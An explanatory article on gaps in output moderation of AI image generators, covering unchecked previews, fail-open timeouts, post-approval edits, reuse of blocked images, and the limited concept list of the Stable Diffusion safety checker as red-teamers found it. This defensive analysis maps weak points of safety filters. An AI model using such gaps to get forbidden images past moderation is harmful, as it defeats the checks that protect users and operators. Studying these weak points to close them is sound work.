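# The gap between image generation and output moderation in multimodal AI systems

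## How an image request passes through a multimodal system

A multimodal AI system takes in and produces more than one kind of data, most often text and pictures. In OpenAI's ChatGPT, a user can type a description or upload a photograph and get a new picture back seconds later. Companies that run such services forbid certain pictures and enforce the ban mostly with software. Some checks examine the request before generation starts, and others examine the generated picture. Output moderation, the checking of generated pictures, has two weak points. First, a picture has to exist before software can check it, so a copy may get out before the check is finished. Second, the software can approve a forbidden picture by mistake.

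OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports 4 billion images a week across ChatGPT, the company's coding tool Codex and its API, which lets other firms' programs use its models. At that volume, nearly all checking has to be automatic. OpenAI's system cards, which describe a model's risks, tests and safeguards, give the order in which the checks run. The most detailed account is the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026). Details may have changed since, as OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a separate card for Images 2.6, released on 4 November.

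### From the message to the picture

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of her red bicycle and asks for a watercolour of it leaning against a lighthouse. The message goes first to the chat model, the language model that conducts the conversation. In the conversational version of the API, this model calls the image generator as a tool, as OpenAI's *Image generation* guide explains. It can request a new picture or an edit of one already in the conversation. The prompt that reaches the generator can differ from what the user typed, since the image record in OpenAI's *Images* reference has a field for a revised prompt. The chat model can also decline the request. A developer who uses the simpler Image API specifies the image model directly, so there is no chat model to refuse the request.

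Before the request reaches the image model, language models check it against OpenAI's policies, and the system refuses it if it fails the check. OpenAI calls this step upstream refusal. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) still described the use of classifiers, programs that sort an input into categories such as "violent" or "acceptable", at this step.

The bicycle request passes and enters the image generation system, where it is checked again. A "safety reasoning model", which OpenAI trained to reason about the intent behind a prompt, monitors all the text and images that go into the generator. If any of them violates policy, the system blocks generation. OpenAI also analyses uploaded images and prompts in combination to catch malicious edits. A holiday snapshot of a stranger is harmless, but combining it with an instruction to change the person's clothes can amount to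 abuse, even though the instruction may be harmless on its own.

Uploads are also checked for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes two methods. Hash matching compares a file's numerical fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn looks for material not yet in any database. The term *prompt filter* covers any of these checks on a user's text and images that runs before generation starts.

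The generator then makes the watercolour, and the safety reasoning model checks the final image before ChatGPT shows it to the user. This check on the generated image is the *output filter*. Some other services could run theirs after delivery. The filter's decision to allow or block the image is the *verdict*, which for the bicycle is "allow". All the checks that a request and its image pass through are together called the *filter stack*.

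The last steps are storage and delivery. OpenAI's current image models return the picture by default as base64, a way of writing image data as plain text, and the API reference also provides for a web address. A web address requires a copy on some server, as does the conversational API's option to refer to an earlier picture by its ID. OpenAI does not say in the 2.5 card whether its servers store a picture before or after the output check. Storing it before the check would do no harm by itself, as long as nobody outside OpenAI could read the copy.

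The delivered watercolour carries metadata in the industry format C2PA and an invisible watermark, Google DeepMind's SynthID, to mark its origin. Monitoring continues after delivery. For biological misuse, for instance, OpenAI uses both automated systems and human reviewers, and suspends some accounts that show a pattern of abuse. A suspension can stop the user's next request, but they already have the picture.

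### Two kinds of generator

OpenAI says the faster of its two current image models takes at least about six seconds to generate an image at its low quality setting. During that time, the image exists in an unfinished form, which varies by generator.

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. In training, its developers add random noise to real pictures, and a neural network learns to estimate what they added. To make a new picture, the system starts with pure noise, which looks like static on an untuned television, and repeatedly removes part of the noise that the network estimates, commonly over tens of steps. The prompt steers each estimate. Early steps settle the layout, such as a pale upright shape where a lighthouse will stand, and later steps add fine details such as spokes and brushstrokes.

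Many diffusion models do this work on a *latent*, a compressed numerical form of the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels. The first versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly available model from 2022, represent a 512 by 512 pixel image with 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432, using a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers in each cell.

An autoregressive model works more like a language model writing a sentence. It represents the image as a sequence of tokens, each a code for a small piece of the picture, and predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens before it. If it generates them row by row from the top, a half-finished watercolour has a complete sky and the lantern of the lighthouse but not yet the bicycle. Other designs generate the coarse structure first and then the detail, and some pass the tokens to a diffusion model for the final rendering.

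OpenAI's DALL·E 3 used diffusion, while the image generation it added to GPT‑4o in March 2025 was autoregressive, according to OpenAI (2025). OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes that generator as embedded in GPT‑4o's architecture, so the chat model and generator are less clearly separated in some systems than in others. OpenAI does not state in the 2.5 card which method its newer image models use.

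Both methods produce intermediate states before the finished picture, and a provider can turn these into previews. Developers using OpenAI's API can request up to three *partial images*, unfinished versions that arrive while generation continues. These can be viewed like any other picture, and OpenAI's *Image Streaming* reference describes the data as "suitable for rendering as an image".

### Scores, thresholds and errors

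Many filters reach a yes-or-no verdict by using a classifier to score how likely an image is to break a rule. The operator chooses a *threshold*, the score at which blocking begins. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) documents a tool that returns both a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm. OpenAI offers this tool to developers for their own applications and does not present it as the filter inside ChatGPT.

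Two rates describe how well a filter does at a given threshold. *Recall* is the share of violating images that it catches. The *false-positive rate* is the share of acceptable images that it wrongly blocks. Take an invented test set of 1,000 images, of which 100 violate the policy and 900 do not, and a filter with scores between 0 and 1:

| Threshold | Violating images blocked (of 100) | Acceptable images blocked (of 900) | Recall | False-positive rate |
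|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 | 9 | 70% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 45 | 90% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 98 | 180 | 98% | 20% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 20 more violating images, but also 36 more acceptable ones. Lowering it further to 0.2 catches only 8 more violating images, along with another 135 acceptable ones.

False positives are a bigger problem in ordinary use, where violating images are much rarer than in a test set. If one image in 1,000 violates the policy, a filter with its threshold at 0.5 catches 900 of the 1,000 violating images in a million and blocks 49,950 acceptable ones. About 98% of the blocked images would be acceptable. At 4 billion images a week, a false-positive rate of 5% would mean roughly 200 million wrongly blocked images. No provider could run a popular product that way, so providers are under constant pressure to set the threshold higher and accept more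 misses.

A better classifier can flag fewer harmless images without missing more abusive ones. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that, in OpenAI's early internal evaluations, a new classifier for child sexual abuse material cut the number of images needing review by 48% while identifying about as many abusive ones. The article adds that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. This is consistent with the 48% reduction, since finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flagged images makes their share 1.9 times as high. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they concern a tool that ranks images for human reviewers, which is a less demanding task than deciding whether to block an image in the seconds before delivery.

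Adding more checks involves the same trade-off. If any layer can block, the system catches everything that any single layer would catch, but it also produces every layer's false alarms. In 2025, OpenAI found that adding the chat model's refusals to its other checks made image generation safer but also more likely to refuse permitted requests.

### What the filters have to stop

In its tests of Images 2.5, OpenAI sorts prohibited images into sexual content, hate, violence and gore, extremism, self-harm, political content, abuse, and violent or nonviolent wrongdoing. A catch-all category includes fabricated or compromising depictions of real people. OpenAI says the risk of convincing deepfakes grows as its newer models produce more realistic images.

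OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with requests for pictures such as infographics about making dangerous substances, and a bioweapons expert judged a few of the results accurate enough to help a novice. In response, OpenAI applied an image-specific biological safety policy to all inputs and outputs.

These harms are not all visible in the image. Gore is, but a fake photograph of a politician is objectionable because of who the person is and because the event never happened, and neither fact is in the pixels. The danger of a biological infographic depends on whether its text is correct. A filter that works well on one of these harms may be nearly useless on another, and some tools do not try to cover them all. According to OpenAI's documentation, its moderation tool for developers checks images for sexual content, violence and self-harm, but checks only text for hate, harassment and sexual content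 involving minors.

### What an outside user can reach and observe

A system's *attack surface* is the set of points where an outsider can put something in or read something out. For an image service, the inputs include the message, uploaded pictures, earlier turns of the conversation and, for developers, the API settings. OpenAI's API, for example, lets developers set moderation to "auto", the default, or "low", which filters less restrictively. The readable outputs are the chat reply, the finished picture or a refusal, and any partial images.

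An outsider can also measure the response time, and an immediate refusal probably comes from a different stage than one that arrives after several seconds. Outsiders do not normally see the scores, the thresholds, the filter's internal workings or the latents. If the service works correctly, they also cannot see a picture that the output filter has blocked before delivery. This makes outside testing difficult, because a researcher who receives a harmless picture in answer to a forbidden request often cannot tell whether a filter intervened or the model redirected the request to safe content, as OpenAI trained the thinking mode of Images 2.0 to do.

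### A gap of time and a gap of perception

The first weak point is the *time gap* between generating an image and reaching a verdict on it. A copy of the image is *released* when it can be read outside the generating system. If the service holds every copy until the filter has allowed the image, the gap does no damage, however long the filter takes. If any copy is released sooner, there is an *exposure window*, which lasts from the first release until the service has enforced a blocking verdict on every copy. Changes made to the image after the verdict are part of the same weak point, because the user then receives a different image from the one the filter approved.

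The *perception gap* occurs when the filter checks an image in time but misclassifies it, because the score falls on the wrong side of the threshold or because the harm depends on something the filter cannot recognise. Delaying the image's release further would not correct the error. A filter with perfect recall would still not help if a user had saved a copy of the image before the filter classified it.

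Partial images involve both gaps. By design, the system sends them before the picture is finished, and an unfinished picture gives a filter less information to work with. In the 2.5 card, OpenAI says that its monitor checks "the final output image" but does not say whether it also checks the previews that developers can request.

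## When an image can be read before it has been judged

Partial images are one of several ways a copy can leave an image service before the output filter finishes checking it. Programmers knew the general problem long before image generators existed. They call it a *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU) fault. A program checks something, but the thing changes before the program acts on it, so the result of the check no longer holds.

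### How far the software fault resembles the image problem

MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, includes a typical example. A program with administrator rights has to write to a file on behalf of an ordinary user. It checks whether the user may write to the file with a certain name and, if so, opens the file with that name and writes to it. However, the name may lead to a different file the second time. If an attacker replaces the file with a link to another one between the two steps, the program uses its own rights to change a file that the user had no permission to change.

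An image service has the same fault if an image can change after the filter approves it. The filter approves the file that an identifier points to, and another part of the service later delivers whatever file the identifier points to at that time.

The definition fits an unchecked preview less well, because the use comes before the check and the picture does not have to change. According to MITRE, the weakness matters for security when an attacker can influence the resource between the check and the use, but a user who receives an unchecked preview does not need to influence anything. Strictly speaking, early release is a mistake in the order of operations. A similar mistake has occurred in software. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, describes a flaw, since patched, in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Versions before 1.0.111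 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted a dialog about trusting it. Rashidi classes this with TOCTOU races because the action could happen before the check was complete. Similarly, a preview can reach the user before the moderation verdict.

MITRE suggests locking the resource before the check so that nobody can alter it until after the use, which works for pictures as well as files. Shortening the interval between check and use, another of its remedies, makes an attack harder but, as MITRE points out, does not fix the problem. MITRE also suggests a second check after the use, which helps most when the damage is reversible, as when a program can restore an overwritten file from a backup. It helps less with pictures, because a service cannot take back a picture that someone has saved.

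MITRE's most basic advice is not to check a resource before using it, because the check creates a false sense of security. That makes sense for files, where a program can give up its extra rights and let the operating system refuse a forbidden write. But if an image service skips the output filter, no later stage will refuse to display the picture.

### The nearest measured parallel

The closest measurements concern AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as an email account or a calendar. An agent might find a free slot in a shared calendar and book a meeting for that time, even though a colleague took the slot while the agent was working out its next step. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) describe *Mind the Gap* as the first study of these time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) faults in AI agents.

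Lilienthal and Hong took the tasks for their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, from AgentDojo, an existing test environment with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office accounts. They started with 97 tasks and removed those about prompt injection, which is a different kind of attack. They also removed tasks with fewer than two tool calls, since the fault needs both a check and a later use. Of the 66 tasks left, they labelled 56 by hand as potentially vulnerable, because an early step read some information and a later step relied on it staying the same.

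They then tried three defences, using GPT-4o as the agent's main model:

- **Rewriting the request** to discourage risky sequences of steps reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring for risky pairs of tool calls** caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences among the benchmark's reference solutions, and only 14% among the plans that the agent produced.
- **Merging two risky calls into one operation** cut the average time between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in the Slack tasks.

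With all three in place, faults occurred in 8% of executed trajectories (the sequences of steps the agent carried out), down from 12%. The average attack window fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08.

If those percentages refer to all 66 tasks, the number of faulty trajectories fell from about eight to about five, which is too small a change to predict how well the defences would work elsewhere. Lilienthal and Hong do not explain why so few executed trajectories were faulty when they had judged most of the plans vulnerable. They also counted risky sequences rather than successful attacks, and they did not test image filters. Research on the fault is sparse even for agents. Of the 39 papers Rashidi collected on the security of agents' actions, only two deal mainly with TOCTOU.

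The timing result is the most relevant one for image services. Merging the calls worked because the model no longer stopped to interpret the first result before making the second call. An agent cannot stop other people from editing a shared calendar, but the operator of an image service controls both the filter and the release, and can close the window completely by making approval trigger release.

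### The length of the exposure window

A simple formula gives the length of the exposure window, W:

W = max(0, enforcement time − first release time)

Previews count as copies here. If the service never releases any copy, W is zero.

In a hypothetical case, a user asks for a forbidden image and the prompt filter misses the request. The first preview is ready after 4 seconds and the final image after 12. The output filter returns a "block" verdict at 13.5 seconds, and by 14 seconds the service has removed every copy it released.

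| What the service releases before the verdict | First release | Verdict enforced | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked previews and the final image | 4 s | 14 s | 10 s |
| Only the final image | 12 s | 14 s | 2 s |
| Nothing | never | 13.5 s | 0 s |

When the service waits for the verdict, every user gets the final image after 13.5 seconds instead of 12, including the great majority whose pictures are acceptable. If it also withholds previews, users see nothing until then, though they could have seen a rough picture after 4 seconds.

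A faster filter does little to shorten the window when previews are unchecked, because most of the window is generation time. Halving the checking time to 0.75 seconds would cut W from 10 seconds to 9.25 with unchecked previews, and from 2 seconds to 1.25 if the service releases only the final image early. Generation can take much longer than in this example. OpenAI warns developers that complex prompts may take up to two minutes.

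The example assumes the service can remove every copy. The service can delete a file from its own server or clear a picture from its own app's screen, but it cannot delete image data it has already sent to another company's program, or a copy a user has saved. For those copies, the enforcement time never comes and W has no upper limit. Fast removal therefore protects people who might come across a forbidden picture by accident, but does little against someone who asked for the picture and is waiting for it.

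### Previews

Developers using OpenAI's API can request up to three previews of an image, though they may get fewer if the generator finishes quickly. If they request none, they get only the final image. They can also get previews while the system edits an existing picture.

Each preview message contains the image data and details such as size, format and quality. OpenAI lists no field for a moderation result in these messages or in the one that delivers the final image. The lack of such a field is not evidence that the check is missing, because a service that sends only approved images has no need to label them.

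OpenAI also tells developers that it filters all generated images. This could include unfinished previews, but neither the developer guide nor the system card for Images 2.5 makes that clear. OpenAI may well check every preview without documenting it. Companies often leave out details of their safeguards, so the lack of documentation is not evidence that previews go unchecked.

The simplest way to close the gap is to show a progress bar instead of previews. A service that wants to keep previews can hold each one until it passes a check. In the invented example, a check of 1.5 seconds would delay the first preview from 4 seconds to 5.5. With three previews, the service would run four checks per picture instead of one, and each extra check could block an acceptable picture by mistake. Ordinary classifiers are also less reliable on unfinished images, so a preview that passes is less certain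 to be acceptable than a final image that passes.

A service that approves a preview still has to check the final image, because the generator keeps changing the image after the preview and may add something that was not there when the filter ran. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) fault in the strict sense.

### Checks that run after delivery

Some services show users output before checking it. The best documented examples come from text. A chat model produces its answer piece by piece, and users like to read along, so the operator has to choose between showing the words as they are generated and checking them before anyone reads them.

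Microsoft's 2024 documentation for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service, *Content filtering*, describes both options. By default, the system collects text in a buffer, checks it and releases it in chunks. With the alternative, the Asynchronous Filter, the system sends each word immediately while the filter runs in parallel. If the filter finds a violation, Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, and the stream stops.

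Microsoft includes a sample in which a user asks for the lyrics of a well-known song. The system streams the words one by one, and the filter flags protected material only afterward. The flag covers almost 1,000 characters of text already sent.

When Microsoft (2023) announced this option, it limited access to approved customers, because users might receive harmful text that the default mode would have stopped. Microsoft's later guide, *Content streaming*, lists both modes as generally available to all customers, though still only for text. Microsoft recommends the default for uses such as public chatbots in regulated industries, and for any application that cannot remove text after displaying it. It recommends the asynchronous mode where speed is critical and the developer can hide text afterwards, for example in internal programming tools. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers the same two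 modes, according to its *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. It also buffers by default, which AWS says adds some delay but improves accuracy.

Late checking is harder to justify for images than for text. Text arrives in sequence, so a signal after 1,000 characters can still stop the rest of a long answer, but a finished image arrives all at once, and a signal after that is too late to stop any of it. Late checking also spares the user less disruption with images. Buffering interrupts text that people are reading as it appears, but a user who has waited 12 seconds for an image will hardly notice another 1.5 seconds.

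The remedy is to hold the picture until the filter has approved it. If a slower, more thorough check would keep users waiting too long, the operator can run a fast filter before release and the slow one afterwards. Users may then see a picture that the fast filter missed before the slow one catches it.

### Copies at a readable address

Some services return a web address instead of the image data. This suits asynchronous requests, in which a developer's program submits a job, receives an address immediately and fetches the image later. The address exists before the image does, so the image can be read before it has been judged if the service makes it available there before the moderation decision.

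The image company Bria works this way. According to Bria's *Content Moderation*, a blocked picture's address leads to an empty, zero-byte file, while approved pictures remain available at their own addresses. This description could fit either of two systems, and Bria does not say which it uses. One waits for the verdict and then writes either the picture or an empty file, so W is zero. The other writes the picture first and overwrites it if the filter blocks it, so W lasts from the first write to the second.

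A service can ensure that W is zero by having the generator save the picture in private storage, where only the service's own programs can read it. The filter checks the picture there, and after approval the service copies the file to a public address or unlocks the existing address. A long, random address can't replace private storage, because anyone who has the address can open the file, and the service may already have given it to the person who asked for the forbidden picture.

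Private storage also makes a blocked picture easier to remove, because the picture has not been copied to a content delivery network. Many websites use these networks, which are sets of servers in different places, to keep copies of pictures close to users. If a blocked picture was ever public, deleting the original may leave copies on those servers, and the exposure window stays open until the last copy is gone.

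### Verdicts that the client has to enforce

Even when a filter finishes in time, a flagged picture can still reach the user if the service leaves enforcement to someone else. Leonardo, another image company, describes this design in its *Guide to Handling Not Safe for Work Image Generation (NSFW)*. By default, its API blocks a request if the prompt fails moderation. It returns each finished picture's web address with a true-or-false label for "not safe for work" content, such as nudity. The developer can then choose to hide flagged pictures from users.

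OpenAI, Bria and Leonardo therefore do different things with a finished picture that fails the output check:

| Company | Output moderation | What the developer receives | Who withholds the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On, with a stricter and a looser setting | An error | OpenAI |
| Bria | Off unless the developer turns it on | An error or, for an asynchronous request, an empty file | Bria |
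| Leonardo | Labels finished pictures | The picture's address and a warning label | The developer |

The error OpenAI returns for a blocked request can include a broad category, such as violence, and the stage at which the block happened (input, output or, rarely, unknown). It leaves out the internal labels and scores. Honest developers can therefore learn roughly what to change, but nobody can see how close a picture came to the threshold.

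Leonardo sends its label in the same message as the picture's address, but by the time the developer's program receives them, the picture has already left the generating system. The exposure window stays open until that program discards the picture, and it never closes if the developer ignores the label. Leonardo offers stricter controls on request and recommends that developers who need more control add their own moderation, such as another company's detection system or human reviewers.

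Letting developers decide whether to moderate outputs makes sense because they serve different audiences. Bria's moderation covers swimwear, alcohol and casino games as well as gore and hate symbols, so a clothes shop could hardly use it when generating swimwear images. That may be one reason why the feature is off by default. Bria says it trains its models only on licensed data chosen to exclude harmful material, and describes moderation as an additional layer of protection, but while the feature is off there is no output verdict to enforce.

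A design that relies on labels can still be safe if the developer's server reads the label and drops a flagged picture before sending anything to the user's device. Hiding the picture in the user's browser or app is too late, because the device already has the picture's data or address. In 2024, Microsoft let only approved customers use its "annotate only" option, which turned off blocking and returned just the filter's findings.

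### Pictures that change after approval

Services often process a picture after generating it, such as by enlarging it, cropping it, converting its format, combining it with another or adding information about its origin. If any of this happens after the check, the user receives a file that the filter never examined.

MITRE lists a comparable case from browser security, in which an attacker could get an untrusted add-on installed by replacing its file after verification but before the browser ran it. A service can prevent this by tying each verdict to the exact file. When the filter approves a picture, the service computes a cryptographic hash, a short code derived from the file's contents that changes if even one bit changes, and stores it with the verdict. Before delivery, it computes the hash again and refuses to send the file if the two codes differ, even if the file name is the same.

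MITRE advises locking a resource before checking it, because otherwise someone can change it between the check and the lock. For an image service, this means freezing the file before the filter reads it and computing the hash from that frozen copy.

Such a strict match also rejects harmless changes. Adding a line of metadata gives the file a new hash, although the picture looks the same. A service can avoid this by running the filter last, on the file in its final form. If the file has to be processed later, for example when a user enlarges a picture the next day, the service needs to check the result again. Enlarged pictures should get a full check, because software that enlarges them with a neural network adds fine detail that was not in the original.

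### Blocked pictures as material for later edits

A developer can edit an earlier picture through OpenAI's conversational API just by giving the picture's ID, or the ID of the earlier response, and describing the change.

If a service kept blocked pictures and accepted their IDs, a user could edit a picture they were never allowed to see. An instruction to brighten the background is harmless by itself and would give a prompt filter no information about the picture. The output filter would then have to catch the edited version, which gives the user another chance of getting it approved by mistake.

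To prevent this, the service can delete blocked pictures, or store the verdict with each picture and refuse any edit that refers to a blocked one. It can also treat a stored picture like a new upload and check it again before every edit. Checking again also helps because the company may have tightened its rules or improved its filter, so a picture that passed months ago might not pass today.

OpenAI does not say what happens to blocked images in this situation. Its sample error message for a blocked request contains no image ID, and its safety monitor covers all images that enter the generator. Both details suggest that a developer could not easily reuse a blocked image, but neither proves it.

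### Batches with mixed verdicts

OpenAI's API can generate several pictures from one request, and some may pass the filter while others fail. Bria returns the pictures that pass and indicates which it blocked, at least when the program waits for the result. In 2024, if a developer requested several text answers from Microsoft and the filter blocked one, Microsoft still returned the others.

If a service treats a batch of pictures as a single item and releases them all once the first has passed, users can see the others before they have been checked. The service can prevent this by checking each picture separately and holding it until its check is finished. It can then release each picture as soon as it passes, or wait for the slowest check and deliver the batch together.

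The service also has to decide whether one blocked picture should stop the others. Suppose a user requests four pictures, all four violate the rules, and the service uses the filter from the earlier invented test set, which has a recall of 90%. Assume also that the filter's errors on different pictures are independent. If the service blocks only the pictures that the filter flags, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If a single flag blocks the whole batch, a picture gets through only when the filter misses all four, which has a 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, chance of happening.

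Under the stricter rule, ordinary users would get no pictures back from about 19% of harmless four-picture batches, because the chance that the filter wrongly flags at least one of the four is 1 − 0.95⁴.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since four pictures from the same prompt tend to look alike. If the filter always made the same mistake on all four, both rules would let forbidden pictures through 10% of the time and reject 5% of harmless batches. In a real service, errors would probably fall between fully independent and identical, so the stricter rule would catch more forbidden pictures, but by a smaller margin than in the first calculation.

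### Checks that time out

Sometimes the filter returns no result because it has crashed or has too many pictures to check. Engineers say that a system *fails open* if it then lets the picture through and *fails closed* if it blocks it.

In 2024, if Microsoft's text filter was down or could not finish in time, the request completed without filtering, and the response included an error message indicating this. Microsoft advised developers to check for that message. A developer who overlooked it would show users unchecked text that could have been withheld. Microsoft's example concerned text rather than images, and the rule may have changed since.

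If the service fails open, a forbidden picture stays exposed indefinitely because there is no verdict to enforce. Failing open also gives an attacker a reason to overload the filter. If the service fails closed, an overload only stops pictures from coming out.

The drawback is that any fault in the filter then disrupts the product. OpenAI makes 4 billion pictures a week, and if one check in 1,000 timed out at that scale, 4 million pictures a week would be affected. The service could send them out unchecked (failing open) or refuse them (failing closed), even though nearly all would be harmless. If it refused them by default, it could still recover many by keeping each picture in private storage and running the check again. The user would wait a few seconds longer and would see an error only if the second check also failed.

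## What an output filter sees and what it misses

Holding every image until the output filter has finished prevents users from seeing unchecked images, but the filter can still misclassify them. The kinds of mistakes it makes depend partly on how it classifies images, and developers have used three main designs.

### Comparing an image with fixed concepts

The first public versions of Stable Diffusion came with an output filter called the safety checker. It relies on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns an image or text into an *embedding*, a list of several hundred numbers. Training gives matching images and captions similar embeddings, so the embedding of a horse photograph is close to that of the words "a horse".

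CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* names CLIP as the parent model, but under training data, evaluation and speed it has only "More information needed". Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, therefore worked out the method from the published code:

1. CLIP turns the finished image into an embedding, x.
2. The filter compares x with 17 stored embeddings, c₁ to c₁₇, each representing a forbidden concept.
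3. If x is too similar to any of them, the user gets a black picture.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

cos(x, c) = (x · c) / (‖x‖ ‖c‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides by the lengths of the two embeddings. A value of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. For the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Each concept has its own threshold tᵢ, and the filter blocks the image if cos(x, cᵢ) > tᵢ for at least one concept. If an image comes close to one of three additional "special care" concepts, the filter lowers the other 17 thresholds and so blocks more readily.

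The developers published the filter's concept embeddings without the words behind them, to spare users explicit language. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by computing embeddings for many candidate words and looking for matches. All 17 concepts were sexual, and the three special-care concepts described children. None covered violence or gore, so the filter let such images through.

This design is cheap. It takes one pass through CLIP and 20 short comparisons, and a developer can add a concept without any training.

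### Training a classifier on labelled images

A trained classifier learns from examples of acceptable and unacceptable pictures. According to Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, such filters typically combine a component that extracts features from the image, often CLIP, with a small final part that sorts the result into safe and unsafe. The simplest final part is a linear probe, which computes a score:

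s = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is again the embedding, w and b are the weights and constant set by training, and σ maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The calculation is close to the safety checker's, except that w is learned from labelled pictures, whereas c comes from a word. The filter can therefore learn distinctions that no single word expresses.

The filter takes only the image as input and returns a score for each category the developer trained it to detect. Some classifiers don't use CLIP. NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, was trained from scratch on 160,000 labelled images. OpenAI built its own output classifier for racy images and evaluated it in the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023).

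These classifiers are small and fast, so researchers often prefer them to larger models. But when the rules change, the developer usually has to label new examples and retrain the classifier.

### Giving a model the policy in writing

The third design uses a multimodal language model. The operator gives it the image, written rules and sometimes the user's prompt. The model answers in words, and a program converts the answer into a verdict. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a simple example. Its instruction lists ten categories, from hate to political misinformation, and the model must answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the image contains any of them. The safety reasoning model that checks finished pictures in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* appears to be of this kind, though OpenAI does not publish the rules in the form the model receives them.

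The time a filter takes to check an image depends mostly on how much the model writes before it answers. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured between 43 milliseconds and 20 seconds per image across models. One model from Alibaba's Qwen family took 89 milliseconds when it answered directly and 20.3 seconds when it reasoned first. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 took about one second. The filter that Song and colleagues trained took 164 milliseconds because it normally answers in five tokens or fewer.

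Longer reasoning does not always improve accuracy. It raised the small Qwen model's accuracy from 52% to 63%, but the filter that Song and colleagues trained to reason first was about 70% accurate, compared with 78% for the version that answered immediately.

| Design | Input | Output | Time per image | How to change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed concepts | Image | Similarity to each concept | One pass through CLIP; no published timing | Add or remove an embedding |
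| Trained classifier | Image | Score per category | Usually one pass through a small network | Label new examples and retrain |
| Written policy | Image, rules, sometimes the prompt | A verdict in words, sometimes with a category or reason | 0.04 to 20 seconds in tests | Edit the text |

Editing the policy text only helps if the model follows the new version. To test this, Song and colleagues paired 265 images with different policies, so that almost every image was acceptable under some and forbidden under others. A policy for medical education might allow nudity in an anatomical picture, while a policy for families forbids it. A model scored on a pair only if it got both verdicts right. GPT-5.4 scored 46%, Google's Gemini-3-Flash-Preview 51%, and the purpose-built filter 72%. On policies that weren't in its training, however, the filter got 70% of individual verdicts right, compared with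 Gemini's 78%. People got 89% right overall.

In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that Llama Guard, Meta's moderation model, scored 100 under one of five policies, 42 under another and 0 under the other three. A filter would produce this pattern if it gave much the same verdict regardless of the policy.

### Agreement with human labels

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (CVPR 2026) compared the Stable Diffusion safety checker and two newer filters with human judgment. Two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe and settled their disagreements by discussion. The safety checker agreed with the final labels on 59.0% of the images, a trained classifier from the earlier study *Unsafe Diffusion* on 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API on 89.2%.

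These figures measure agreement with the labels, not recall. Agreement counts correctly allowed images as well as correctly blocked ones, so it depends on the mix of safe and unsafe images in the sample. If 100 of the 400 images were unsafe, for example, a filter that allowed everything would agree with the labels 75% of the time while catching none of the unsafe images.

The 89.2%, or 43 disagreements in 400 images, could also reflect very different error rates. If all 43 were unsafe images that the filter allowed, recall in this invented mix would be 57% and the false-positive rate zero. If all 43 were safe images that it blocked, recall would be 100% and the false-positive rate 14%. The *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* supplement reports neither rate.

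The safety checker's poor result of 59% depends on how well its list of concepts matches the study's labels at least as much as on how well it recognises nudity. The wider study used prompts for violent, disturbing, hateful and political pictures as well as sexual ones, and the checker has no concepts for most of these.

Human labels are imperfect too, so some of what counts as a filter's error is a case on which people disagree. Before their discussion, the two annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.786 (Cohen's kappa). If half the images were unsafe, they agreed on about 89% of them, and on somewhat more if the mix was less even. In *UnsafeBench*, where Qu and colleagues labelled over 12,000 images themselves, a similar measure was only 0.47.

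### Categories outside the filter's scope

OpenAI's Moderation API checks images for only some of the categories it checks in text. OpenAI lists hate, harassment, sexual content involving minors, and the "illicit" category, which covers advice on committing crimes, as text only. The "illicit" category therefore covers a written guide to shoplifting but not the same guide drawn as a poster, unless the developer extracts the words and submits them separately.

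The document does not report how well the tool works on the image categories it covers. OpenAI's published scores are for text only and come from tests in September 2024. They give the area under the precision–recall curve, where *precision* is the share of flagged items that violate the policy. This measure summarises performance over all possible thresholds, and a perfect filter scores 1. The scores range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, but a developer cannot infer from the higher score how well the tool recognises sexual images.

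Coverage also affects how much unsafe material there appears to be. *No Safe Dose* (2026) ran four classifiers on the same generated images, and they flagged between 9.2% and 19.3% of those from one version of the generator because they differed in policy, coverage and strictness. All four still ranked the main versions of the generator in the same order, so such classifiers can be useful for comparing models even when their absolute figures are unreliable.

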